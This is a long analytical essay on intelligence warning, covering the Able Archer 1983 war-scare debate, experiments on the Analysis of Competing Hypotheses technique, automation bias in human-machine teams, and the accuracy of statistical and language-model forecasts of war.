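Historians have argued since the 1990s about whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack during Able Archer. Fischer's study for the CIA, *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), did much to establish the view that the scare was genuine, and Jones later published a book that treated the exercise as a near disaster. A 2014 post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, argued that RYAN had contributed to the risk of nuclear war through miscalculation.

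Simon Miles took the opposite view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on archives of former Warsaw Pact countries. He argues that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. The Stasi files partly support this. East Germany began systematic collection only in 1985. According to a record dated 7 November 1983, the day the exercise began, KGB foreign intelligence chief Vladimir Kryuchkov had told East German officials that the KGB was still working on the problem and had made no central decisions.

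Fischer has become more cautious. He writes that most commentators, himself above all, were "mesmerized" by the tone of the KGB cables and Gordievsky's accounts. He later came to see Soviet leaders as nervous but not terrified. In July 1981, two months after he launched RYAN, Andropov told the head of the Stasi privately that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to force concessions, but added that he might be wrong. In May 1983, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

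There is little evidence about the days of the exercise itself. Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its offices in Western Europe an urgent telegram that described an alert at American bases and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. No one has published the text, and no RYAN report from that month has surfaced. The air force alert is better documented, but commanders' actions do not establish what the Politburo believed. Even the Board, which had little doubt that the exercise worried the Soviet Union, wrote that the depth of the concern was difficult to gauge.

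Miles and Fischer, in his later work, have the better case about the leaders, whose private remarks do not sound like those of men expecting an attack within days. But an alert can be dangerous even if the leaders are calm. Aircraft with nuclear weapons were at thirty minutes' readiness, Andropov was seriously ill, and a mistaken report might have reached people less calm than Gromyko. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of war from these facts.

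### Weighing the cost of being wrong

The Board's proposed remedy does not depend on who is right about the scare. For the most important questions, it wanted analysts to describe each major explanation of the evidence in full instead of looking for a single conclusion. The three explanations in this case were that Soviet leaders were using fear as propaganda, that factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the threat for their own purposes, and that the leaders really believed the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. Analysts would then give each explanation two weights, one for the rough probability that it is correct and one for the risk to the United States if the government wrongly rejects it.

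The Board gave no figures, but invented ones illustrate the method. Suppose analysts in 1984 put the probability of propaganda at 60 per cent, a power struggle at 25 per cent and real fear at 15 per cent, and that the harm from wrongly rejecting each explanation would be 1, 2 and 100 respectively. Multiplying probability by harm gives 0.6, 0.5 and 15. Real fear is the least probable explanation but deserves by far the most attention, because a government that dismisses it might hold a provocative exercise at the wrong moment. The president would not learn this from an estimate that reported only the most probable explanation.

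The method can mislead if it ignores the harm of wrongly accepting an explanation, as the KGB's behaviour illustrates. For Soviet leaders, wrongly rejecting the possibility of an American first strike might have meant the destruction of their country. On that reasoning, even a very small probability of a strike justified watching blood banks and car parks, and in a crisis it might have seemed to justify striking first. The Board did consider the harm of wrongly accepting an explanation in the American case. It argued that if the United States had mistakenly believed the Soviets were afraid, it would probably have done nothing to make war more likely. A Soviet leadership that mistakenly believed an American attack was coming, however, might have started the war it was trying to avoid.

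Software could do this arithmetic easily and keep all three explanations in the calculation after the analysts had settled on one, but people would still have to list the explanations and estimate the harms. VRYAN only compared a single score with a threshold and offered no alternative explanation for a low score. The Board based its advice on one episode and did not test whether following that advice would help analysts judge an adversary better.

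## Experiments with analysts: structured techniques and machine advice

The Board's advice to write out every major explanation resembles methods that American and British agencies already teach their analysts. These methods, called structured analytic techniques, are written procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. Researchers can test a technique by giving two groups the same problem, teaching the technique to only one, and comparing their performance. They can test advice from a machine the same way. Historians cannot run this kind of comparison on a past case such as October 1973.

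### Why agencies adopted the techniques

The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised and described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought that analysts settled on a favourite explanation too early and then looked for evidence to support it, a habit that psychologists call confirmation bias. In the book, he called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommended it especially for controversial questions, because the written steps leave a record of what the analyst considered.

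Such techniques were optional for years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which American and British leaders had justified with false intelligence about Iraqi weapons, official reviews partly blamed analysts' reasoning. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that an American law of 2004 made the techniques mandatory, and that Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms. Agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, and few people tried to find out whether they worked.

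### A worked matrix

An analyst using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) lists every hypothesis and all the relevant evidence, then draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. She rates each item against every hypothesis before moving to the next item, using a scale from +2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent). She removes items that do not help to distinguish the hypotheses and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks first. She then checks whether the result depends on a few doubtful items, reports her conclusion and lists what to watch for next.

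Suppose a neighbouring army gathers near the border. It may be preparing an attack, holding an exercise or bluffing to extract concessions. The table gives invented ratings for four indicators. The percentage beside each rating is the chance of seeing that indicator if the hypothesis is true. ACH does not require the analyst to estimate these percentages.

| Indicator | Attack | Exercise | Bluff |
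|---|---|---|---|
| Three divisions move to the border | +2 (90%) | +2 (90%) | +2 (90%) |
| Blood supplies reach field hospitals | +2 (80%) | −2 (10%) | −1 (30%) |
| The government names a date for the troops to go home | −1 (40%) | +2 (80%) | −1 (30%) |
| The government makes no demands | +1 (60%) | +2 (90%) | −2 (10%) |
| Total of negative ratings | −1 | −2 | −4 |

The most dramatic item, the movement of three divisions, does not affect the ranking because it fits all three hypotheses equally well. An analyst who already believed in the exercise might have counted it as support. The best feature of the method is that it lays the ratings side by side, which shows that the movement supports the attack hypothesis just as much.

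ACH ranks attack first. Applying Bayes' rule to the percentages gives the same result if the three hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, with the probability of attack at about 70 per cent. But if 85 per cent of such build-ups are exercises, 10 per cent are bluffs and 5 per cent are preparations for attack, the probability of an exercise is about 85 per cent and that of an attack about 13 per cent. ACH still ranks attack first because it has no step for base rates, so an analyst who relied on it would wrongly report attack as the most likely explanation.

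The method also leaves out supporting evidence when it adds up the scores. Mandel and colleagues describe a hypothesis that four items of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts. It scores −2 and ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support but only one mild contradiction. They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but hardly any single report could refute the claim that a particular government is planning a war.

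An adversary who knows the method can exploit the scoring rule with little effort. Suppose the neighbour lets the analyst intercept an order releasing some reservists, as Egypt did two days before it attacked in 1973, and then a notice granting officers leave. The analyst rates each message −1 for attack, +2 for exercise and +1 for bluff. The total for attack falls to −3, the other two totals do not change, and exercise replaces attack in first place.

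The analyst made two mistakes. She asked how likely an attacker would be to release reservists, when she should have asked how likely an attacker who knew she was listening would be to send that message. If he would be as likely to send it as a general planning an exercise, the message, like the three divisions, doesn't help her tell an attack from an exercise. She also treated two messages as independent when both came from one decision to deceive. ACH includes no warning against this. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence, and did so more when the overlap was made more obvious.

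### Early trials

In 1989 Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner ran one of the first relevant experiments, though it did not test ACH. They asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts which of three routes an enemy would use to attack and how confident they were. The analysts then received 45 reports in three batches. Each batch contained three reports supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones, so together the reports gave no reason to become more confident in either. Confidence tended to rise anyway, whichever route the pair had chosen. The analysts usually recognised reports that contradicted their choice but gave them less weight. Sometimes they dismissed these reports as enemy deception, which an analyst who expects it can use to explain away almost any contrary fact.

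Robert Folker, an American air force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal reasoning about ten years later. The method helped analysts find the right answer to one of his two problems but not to the other, although the Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that he had found significant advantages.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the first experiment to test whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. The participants were 24 employees of a research corporation, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They considered three explanations for the April 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds, and after each round divided 100 points among the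 explanations. Half of them filled in an ACH matrix as they read. The experiment is also known as Lehner and colleagues (2008), after its later journal publication.

The participants rarely misread evidence. Of 984 ratings of items that pointed one way, only 14 went the other way. But they gave more weight to items that favoured the explanation they already preferred. Among participants without analyst experience, the correlation between confidence in an explanation and the ratings of later evidence for it was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

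This is the best experimental result for ACH, but it comes from comparing a group of seven people with a group of five. The people ACH helped were also not the kind that agencies employ. Nobody has conclusively established why the turret exploded, so the experiment could not show whether ACH led anyone to the correct explanation.

### Fifty British analysts

The most informative trial gave analysts a problem whose answer could be calculated. Fifty British analysts in training, with an average of 14 months' experience, had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent). They also had 12 facts about the man, such as his age and the languages he spoke, and the percentage of each tribe that shared each one. In the scenario he had taken a truth serum, so they could assume he was not lying. If the facts are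 independent of one another within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent. The researchers randomly assigned half the analysts to learn ACH and then use it on the problem. The others learned it afterwards.

Mandel and colleagues found that the analysts' probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that is not statistically significant. Numbers chosen at random would have been off by 33. ACH made analysts better at judging which facts were useful, but it did not make their probabilities more accurate. Their ratings of the facts had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Each analyst's probabilities should also have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without.

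By the same measure, an analyst who ignored all 12 facts and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have missed by 9.5 points, a smaller error than most of the analysts made.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 who used ACH picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Three of the ACH group used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained group, which suggests that a method with no step for base rates discourages people from using them. Only five of the ACH group followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most counted evidence both for and against, as did most of the untrained analysts whose method the researchers could determine. Confirmation bias, which ACH was meant to correct, was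 uncommon even among the untrained.

The trial therefore tested ACH as people use it after half a day's training, and a defender of the method could argue that better training would give a better result. But the rule that analysts ignored is also the hardest to justify, and an analyst who followed it would lose useful information.

### Later tests

Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates messier evidence and asked them to judge whether graffiti was the work of a gang member or a street artist. The evidence included phrases such as "highly likely" and came from informants of varying reliability. Participants first stated what probability they attached to each phrase and each grade of informant, so the researchers could compare their conclusions with what their own numbers implied. ACH users were no more consistent than the others. They also tended to rate a report that favoured neither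 hypothesis as if it supported whichever one it mentioned. The experiment had no correct answers, so it measured how consistent people's reasoning was, not how accurate.

Martha Whitesmith's 2019 experiment came closer to real intelligence work, using the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to the country's agencies and a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence read first or last. The possibility that somebody was lying had the most influence on whether participants believed a piece of information. The experiment had about a 78 per cent chance of detecting a large benefit but only a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium one, so a medium benefit remains possible.

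Many of these experiments used people who were not analysts. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter in Whitesmith's book on the subject, pools earlier experiments and finds no compelling evidence that the two biases affect intelligence problems differently from other problems. This finding makes results from students and graduates more relevant, although it is more about the kind of problem than the solver's experience.

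John Wilcox and Mandel later searched for all experiments on the technique and found six, described in seven articles. Their *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) concluded that the method as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, though parts of it may be useful. They advise agencies not to require analysts to learn or use it. Mandel had worked on several of the experiments, but Whitesmith independently reached a similar result.

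### Correcting and averaging the answers

In the trial with British analysts, a simple arithmetic correction made the estimates more accurate, which the technique had not done. If an analyst's four probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, at least one must be too high, and a program can adjust them to the nearest set that adds up to 100. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This correction, a form of recalibration, cut the average error of all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of the whole group cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61 per cent. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts gave much of the benefit.

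Mandel and colleagues caution that averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, because random answers to a question with four options average out at 25 per cent each, which is never very far wrong. On this problem, giving every tribe 25 per cent would have missed by 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst did even after correction. Averaging more analysts' answers also brought the four tribes closer to the right order, which did not happen with the random numbers, and this is better evidence of shared knowledge. Even so, the average of all 50 analysts was hardly more accurate than the population shares they had been given at the start.

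Another kind of recalibration uses analysts' past accuracy. Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious. If events that a unit calls 70 per cent likely happen 85 per cent of the time, a manager can replace 70 with 85 in future reports. An agency may have enough past forecasts to do this for elections and ceasefires, but not for surprise attacks by a particular neighbour.

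American agencies have also run a classified prediction market, in which analysts stake points on future events and see the combined forecast. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that the market was substantially more accurate than conventional intelligence reports on the same questions. But the reports seldom gave numbers, so readers had to estimate the probabilities the reports implied. After reading the reports, those readers also made their own forecasts, which were marginally more accurate than the market's. The study is therefore weak evidence that the market was more accurate than the reports.

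Averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. It would not have helped Israeli military intelligence in 1973, when nearly all the analysts accepted the same theory. It might even have done harm if a manager had taken their agreement as a reason for more confidence.

### Critics and defenders

In 2016 Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of the RAND Corporation found that US agencies had made little effort to evaluate the techniques they required. The researchers also tried out a way to evaluate them, comparing a small number of intelligence reports that used the techniques with others that did not. The reports that used them covered a wider range of possible outcomes. That is an advantage if it holds generally, but the comparison did not measure accuracy, and analysts may have chosen to use the techniques on questions that already had several plausible answers.

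Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Philip Tetlock made a more basic criticism in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018). They argue that biases come in opposing pairs, so a technique that counters one may produce the other. An analyst who learns to distrust his favourite hypothesis may abandon a correct one when an adversary plants a few contradictions. They also argue that splitting a judgement into many small ones can add random error, because the analyst may be inconsistent at each step.

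The British trial supports the second point. Of the 25 analysts using ACH, only one applied the rating scale consistently, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whom the researchers could assess. Analysts may also disagree about how strong a contradiction must be to be rated −2, so they can agree about the evidence and still reach different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five items mildly contradict hypothesis A and that three items contradict hypothesis B more strongly. All of them rate the five mild contradictions −1, which gives A a total of −5. The first analyst rates each of the other three items −2, which gives B −6 and puts A ahead. The second rates one of them −1 instead and gets a tie. The third is reluctant to use −2 and rates all three −1, which gives B −3 and puts B ahead.

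Defenders reply that the evidence for ACH is better than the critics admit. In a 2017 review of 12 techniques, Stephen Coulthart called the method effective and its evidence highly credible. His judgement is hard to accept now because it came before most of the larger trials, and the earlier ones had small samples and mixed results. Others say that analysts have to do something about bias, but the untrained analysts did at least as well as those who used ACH, and agencies have other options. In one of Mandel's studies, analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives and later chose between them. Only 53 per cent always chose the one they had called more probable. After brief training in Bayes' rule with diagrams that count cases, like the 1,000 imaginary episodes in the mobilisation example, 83 per cent did.

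Another defence is that a written matrix lets a supervisor see how the analyst reasoned, which would be valuable even if the method did not improve accuracy. In the British trial, however, nine of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices. Those matrices would have misled a supervisor about why the analysts believed what they did.

The strongest defence of ACH concerns its first step, listing the hypotheses. The British trial gave participants the four tribes and the Iowa experiment gave them three explanations, so they could not fail for lack of the right hypothesis, as Israeli intelligence did in 1973. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on a well-defined problem should work on a poorly defined one. That is a fair point about the scoring, but the trials never tested whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would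 have missed. RAND's small comparison suggests that it may. An agency could keep the list of hypotheses and the check for evidence that fits all of them, and replace the scoring with probabilities.

### Handing the matrix to a language model

A large language model could list the hypotheses, fill in thousands of ratings and apply the same threshold throughout, which would remove some of the inconsistency found in the trials. The six experiments in the 2024 review all tested people, so they don't show how well a model would perform these tasks.

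Results from a related problem, data analysis, give reason for caution. Researchers had four language models repeatedly analyse the same three datasets to test whether the data supported a given hypothesis. Teams of human researchers had already reached conflicting answers on one of the datasets, which concerned football referees. Independent runs of the models often reached opposite conclusions, even after a separate AI auditor had discarded those with clear errors in method. Telling a model to act as a sceptic or to look for confirmation shifted the results in a predictable direction. An intelligence agency that ran a model once would not know how much the next matrix might differ. It could run the model many times and report the spread, which would be much harder to do with human analysts.

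Philipp Schoenegger, Peter Park and colleagues, including Tetlock, had 991 people answer forecasting questions with help from a language model. Some used one of two assistants built on a leading model of the time, and the rest used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. One assistant was told to reason like the best human forecasters, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the weaker model. The size of the gain is encouraging, but it is less encouraging that the deliberately bad adviser helped about as much as the good one on the main measure. People may have benefited from any informed discussion, without being able to tell good advice from bad.

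### When people follow a machine and when they ignore it

Balakrishnan and colleagues want analysts to treat a model's output as one data point among others and never as finished intelligence. This assumes analysts can judge how much weight it deserves. Psychologists have found that people sometimes give machine advice too much weight and sometimes too little.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports a classic experiment on automation bias. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was right nearly all the time. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent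 of the time. The first error matters more for intelligence warning, because the lack of an alert led people to stop looking.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched a program make forecasts, including mistakes, became less willing to rely on it than on a human, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

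In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both over-reliance on AI advice and aversion to it in a security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Whether people changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the researchers had said the adviser was.

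The results suggest that a short introductory course on AI might make officers trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it cannot show that training would have this effect. The task, recognising aircraft, was also tactical rather than strategic.

Professionals seem to dismiss machine advice too readily more often than they over-rely on it. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that members of the public generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. In a 2023 experiment by Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, 124 Dutch police officers were more willing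 to follow an AI recommendation when it agreed with their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendation did not increase their trust. Analysts who behaved this way would accept advice that confirmed their theories and ignore advice that contradicted them, so they would become more confident but no more accurate.

People do not always over-trust machine advice, either. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no greater tendency to follow an algorithm than a human expert. The last experiment took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly marked families as likely benefit fraudsters, which may have made officials wary.

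### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, machines alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than the human alone but worse than whichever of the two was better, whereas advocates of machine warning usually promise that it will outperform both. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Adding the machine tended to help when the human was the better of the two, but adding the human tended to worsen results when the machine was better.

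Suppose a machine answers 85 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and an analyst working alone answers 75 correctly. The analyst then sees the machine's answers and overrules 20 of them. If she is right on six of the 20, she corrects six errors and introduces 14, so their combined score is 77. To improve on the machine, she must be right more than half the time when they disagree. That requires knowing when the machine is likely to be wrong, which is a different skill from knowing the subject.

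People usually learn that skill from feedback. An air-defence operator gets feedback quickly and can discover which kinds of case the machine gets wrong. An analyst watching for war might work with a program for years and see it correctly report "no attack" every time. She would come to trust it but would have no evidence of how it performs before a real attack.

The experiments also had no opponent who could study how the analysts and the machine worked together. The researchers decided when the advice was right or wrong, whereas an adversary would choose when and how the machine made mistakes. An adversary who knew that analysts followed the machine would only have to deceive the machine. If he knew that they followed it only when it agreed with them, he could act as they already expected without trying to deceive it.

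## Forecasts of war by statistical models and language models

How much attention a model's alarm deserves depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose a program watches 1,000 pairs of states for a month, and in two of those pairs one state attacks the other. The program detects 90 per cent of attacks (its recall) and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the peaceful pairs. On average it will catch 1.8 of the two attacks and raise about 50 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is therefore 1.8 in 51.7, or about 3.5 per cent.

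Better recall hardly helps, because a program that caught both attacks with the same false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 3.9 per cent. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent, or about two false alarms among 998 peaceful pairs. New wars between states are also much rarer than the two a month assumed in this example. If there were two a year, the original program's precision would be about 0.3 per cent.

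### How conflict models learn

The best-documented public forecasts of armed conflict come from VIEWS, an early-warning system run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes its two data tables. One has a row for each country in each month. The other covers Africa and the Middle East, with a row for each month in each square of land about 55 kilometres across. Both tables have about a hundred columns of possible predictors, such as past deaths in the area, and a final column for the number of people killed that month in fighting with a government on at least one side. The researchers train the program on data up to 2017 and test it on later years.

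The last column is mostly zeros, because no such deaths occurred in 87 per cent of the country-months and 99 per cent of the square-months. The column also doesn't record who started the fighting. A forecast of more deaths in a country would be the same whether its neighbour was planning an invasion or its own government was planning an offensive against rebels.

Two scores are common for forecasts of whether fighting will occur. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen place that saw fighting than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the user lowers the threshold to catch more of the real cases. Guessing scores about the base rate.

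The two scores can give very different impressions of the same model, because AUC ignores how rare the event is. The program in the example above has an AUC of at least 0.92 and a precision of 3.5 per cent. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) gives both scores for an earlier version of VIEWS:

| Version of VIEWS | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.632 | 0.049 |
| Baseline plus conflict history | 0.892 | 0.225 |
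| Baseline, conflict history and social and natural geography | 0.923 | 0.227 |
| All groups of predictors | 0.913 | 0.245 |
| Ensemble, a combination of models | 0.948 | 0.277 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the record of past fighting. *The Currents of Conflict* also tested a model that used only the place and time of earlier violence, and the full VIEWS ensemble beat it by just 0.017 in AUC and 0.007 in average precision. HydraNet, a neural network described in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), also uses only past violence. It had higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three types of violence tested.

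These scores are good evidence that the models can rank places by risk. The models can do this mainly because fighting tends to continue where it has begun and to spread nearby. The rankings are useful to an aid agency deciding where to store food, but a government can learn little from them about whether a rival at peace has decided to attack.

### Beating a forecast of no change

A sensible test of a complicated model is whether it beats a very simple one. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) reports on a VIEWS competition to forecast changes in violence in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. According to Hegre and colleagues, the simplest model, which predicted no change, beat most of the entries on common measures of accuracy, and even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

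In the next competition, teams forecast probabilities instead of single numbers. An expected 1.2 deaths might mean a 60 per cent chance of two deaths or a 1 per cent chance of 120, and a government would want to know which. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models that forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Their data ended in April 2024, so the forecasts could not account for an army that began to gather in May.

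The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible number of deaths, it takes the forecast probability of that many deaths or fewer and subtracts 1 if the true number was in that range, or 0 if it was higher. The score is the sum of the squared differences, so a perfect forecast scores zero.

Suppose a peaceful country has a 1 per cent chance of a clash that kills 120 people and a 99 per cent chance of no deaths. A forecast with exactly these odds scores 0.012 if peace holds and 117.6 if the clash happens, an average of 1.188, where lower is better. A forecast of certain peace scores 0 or 120, an average of 1.2. The forecast with the correct odds is therefore only 1 per cent better. A forecast that puts the risk at 5 per cent averages 1.38, and any forecast that puts it above 2 per cent, double the true risk, scores worse on average than a forecast of certain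 peace.

This helps to explain why forecasts of no change are so hard to beat. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* reports a similar pattern with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. HydraNet and VIEWS both clearly beat a no-change forecast on other measures, but the no-change forecast remained competitive on the Brier score because it was so cautious. The CRPS and the Brier score measure how well the probabilities fit the outcomes, but they don't account for how much worse it is to miss a war than to overstate a risk. A government that fears a surprise attack might therefore still prefer a forecast of 5 per cent to one of zero.

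The organisers also supplied simple benchmarks. One predicts zero deaths everywhere. Another, called "conflictology", uses a country's deaths in each of the last 12 months as its forecast. If 10 of those months had no deaths and the others had 5 and 40, it gives a one-in-twelve chance of 40 deaths. If a country has had no deaths for a year, it forecasts none with certainty, so it can never predict a new war. Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker's team entered a model based on the same idea before the organisers adopted it. Hegre and colleagues note that this model by definition cannot predict a change in trend, although they expected it to do well if the benchmark did.

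*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes another entry, which combines many decision trees. It reports that three versions consistently outperformed the benchmarks over six yearly test periods, mainly in regions that had already seen fighting. The improvement over copying the past year is therefore mainly in forecasting the course of existing wars.

### Wars that begin after a long peace

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh explain that countries with recent violence are easy to identify as dangerous, while outbreaks in countries long at peace are rare and much harder to predict. Yet a government would gain most from warning of these outbreaks.

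A good average can hide this failure. Suppose 20 countries have had recent fighting, and 12 of them see more of it next year. Another 150 countries have been peaceful for decades, and war breaks out in two of them. A program that flags only the first 20 will have a precision of 60 per cent and a recall of 86 per cent, but it will miss both wars in the peaceful countries.

A program can learn little from the conflict histories of long-peaceful countries, because they are all the same row of zeros. Mueller and Rauh therefore had a program sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, and used changes in the mix of topics as predictors. They found that the news added useful information about countries without recent violence. Their group's entry in the 2023/24 competition used 15 topics from more than six million articles. News coverage may reflect growing tension before anyone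 is killed, but a leader planning a surprise attack has good reason to keep his plans out of the newspapers.

Balakrishnan and colleagues compare forecasting war with forecasting the weather. Even a rare cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, for which forecasters have plenty of data. Wars are less like this, because their causes interact in more complicated ways and the event that sets one off may involve someone nobody was watching, such as the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation triggered the Arab Spring.

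### Ranking risks without giving dates

Defenders of these models reply that a warning can be useful without a date. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare this to a forest fire, where a forecaster can track how dry the wood is and work out where a fire would spread without knowing when one will start.

The base-rate example supports them. The program flagged about 52 of the 1,000 pairs, and those pairs had a 3.5 per cent chance of an attack. The chance in the other 948 was about 0.02 per cent, some 165 times lower. A government whose analysts closely watched only the 52 pairs would on average cover 1.8 of the two attacks, with about a twentieth of the effort of watching all 1,000. Balakrishnan and colleagues see particular value in this use of forecasts for countries that intelligence services seldom watch. The same alarms would be far too unreliable to justify mobilising an army each time.

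One objection is that experts could often produce the same ranking, as with Niger and Denmark. Some of the people Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed thought that experts and local opinion would reveal the risk of a new conflict more efficiently than AI. In a fair comparison, experts would write their own list first, and researchers would then count the wars that appeared only on the program's list.

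There is little evidence about how much governments gain from the rankings. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a United Nations fund, says that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, but that the project rarely learns how because of political sensitivities. One exception is a scheme with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which aims to build the forecasts into a protocol for releasing money before a food crisis. Canada's defence department is also running its own forecasting competition, with a first prize of $150,000 according to the Government of Canada's *Fast forward* page.

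### Language models against expert forecasters

A language model can forecast events for which there is no dataset of past cases. Given recent news and a question such as "Will these two countries sign a ceasefire by June?", it produces a probability. Researchers can compare its forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, up to May 2026. In four quarterly comparisons, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best automated forecasters, or bots. The bots' scores against the professionals were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where zero would be a tie. The −8.9 result could be due to chance. The gap did not shrink between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025, although individual models improved. The professionals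 could use language models too.

The best bots are nevertheless strong forecasters. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, below the middle of that group.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best model listed, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25. The typical member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in about a year as models overtook them. Extrapolating the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January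 2028. Metaculus projected June 2027 for simple bots, based on its own trend.

The models available by December 2026 were much stronger than those in the comparisons. The older scores are therefore a lower limit on what language models can do, and the best models may already match superforecasters on questions of this kind. OpenAI's paper on international security, discussed earlier, found that AI does about as well as experts.

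A good overall score on ForecastBench would not show how well a model forecasts wars, because the model could earn it mainly on questions about economics. Half of the benchmark's questions come from databases that track things like share prices, economic statistics and violent events. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

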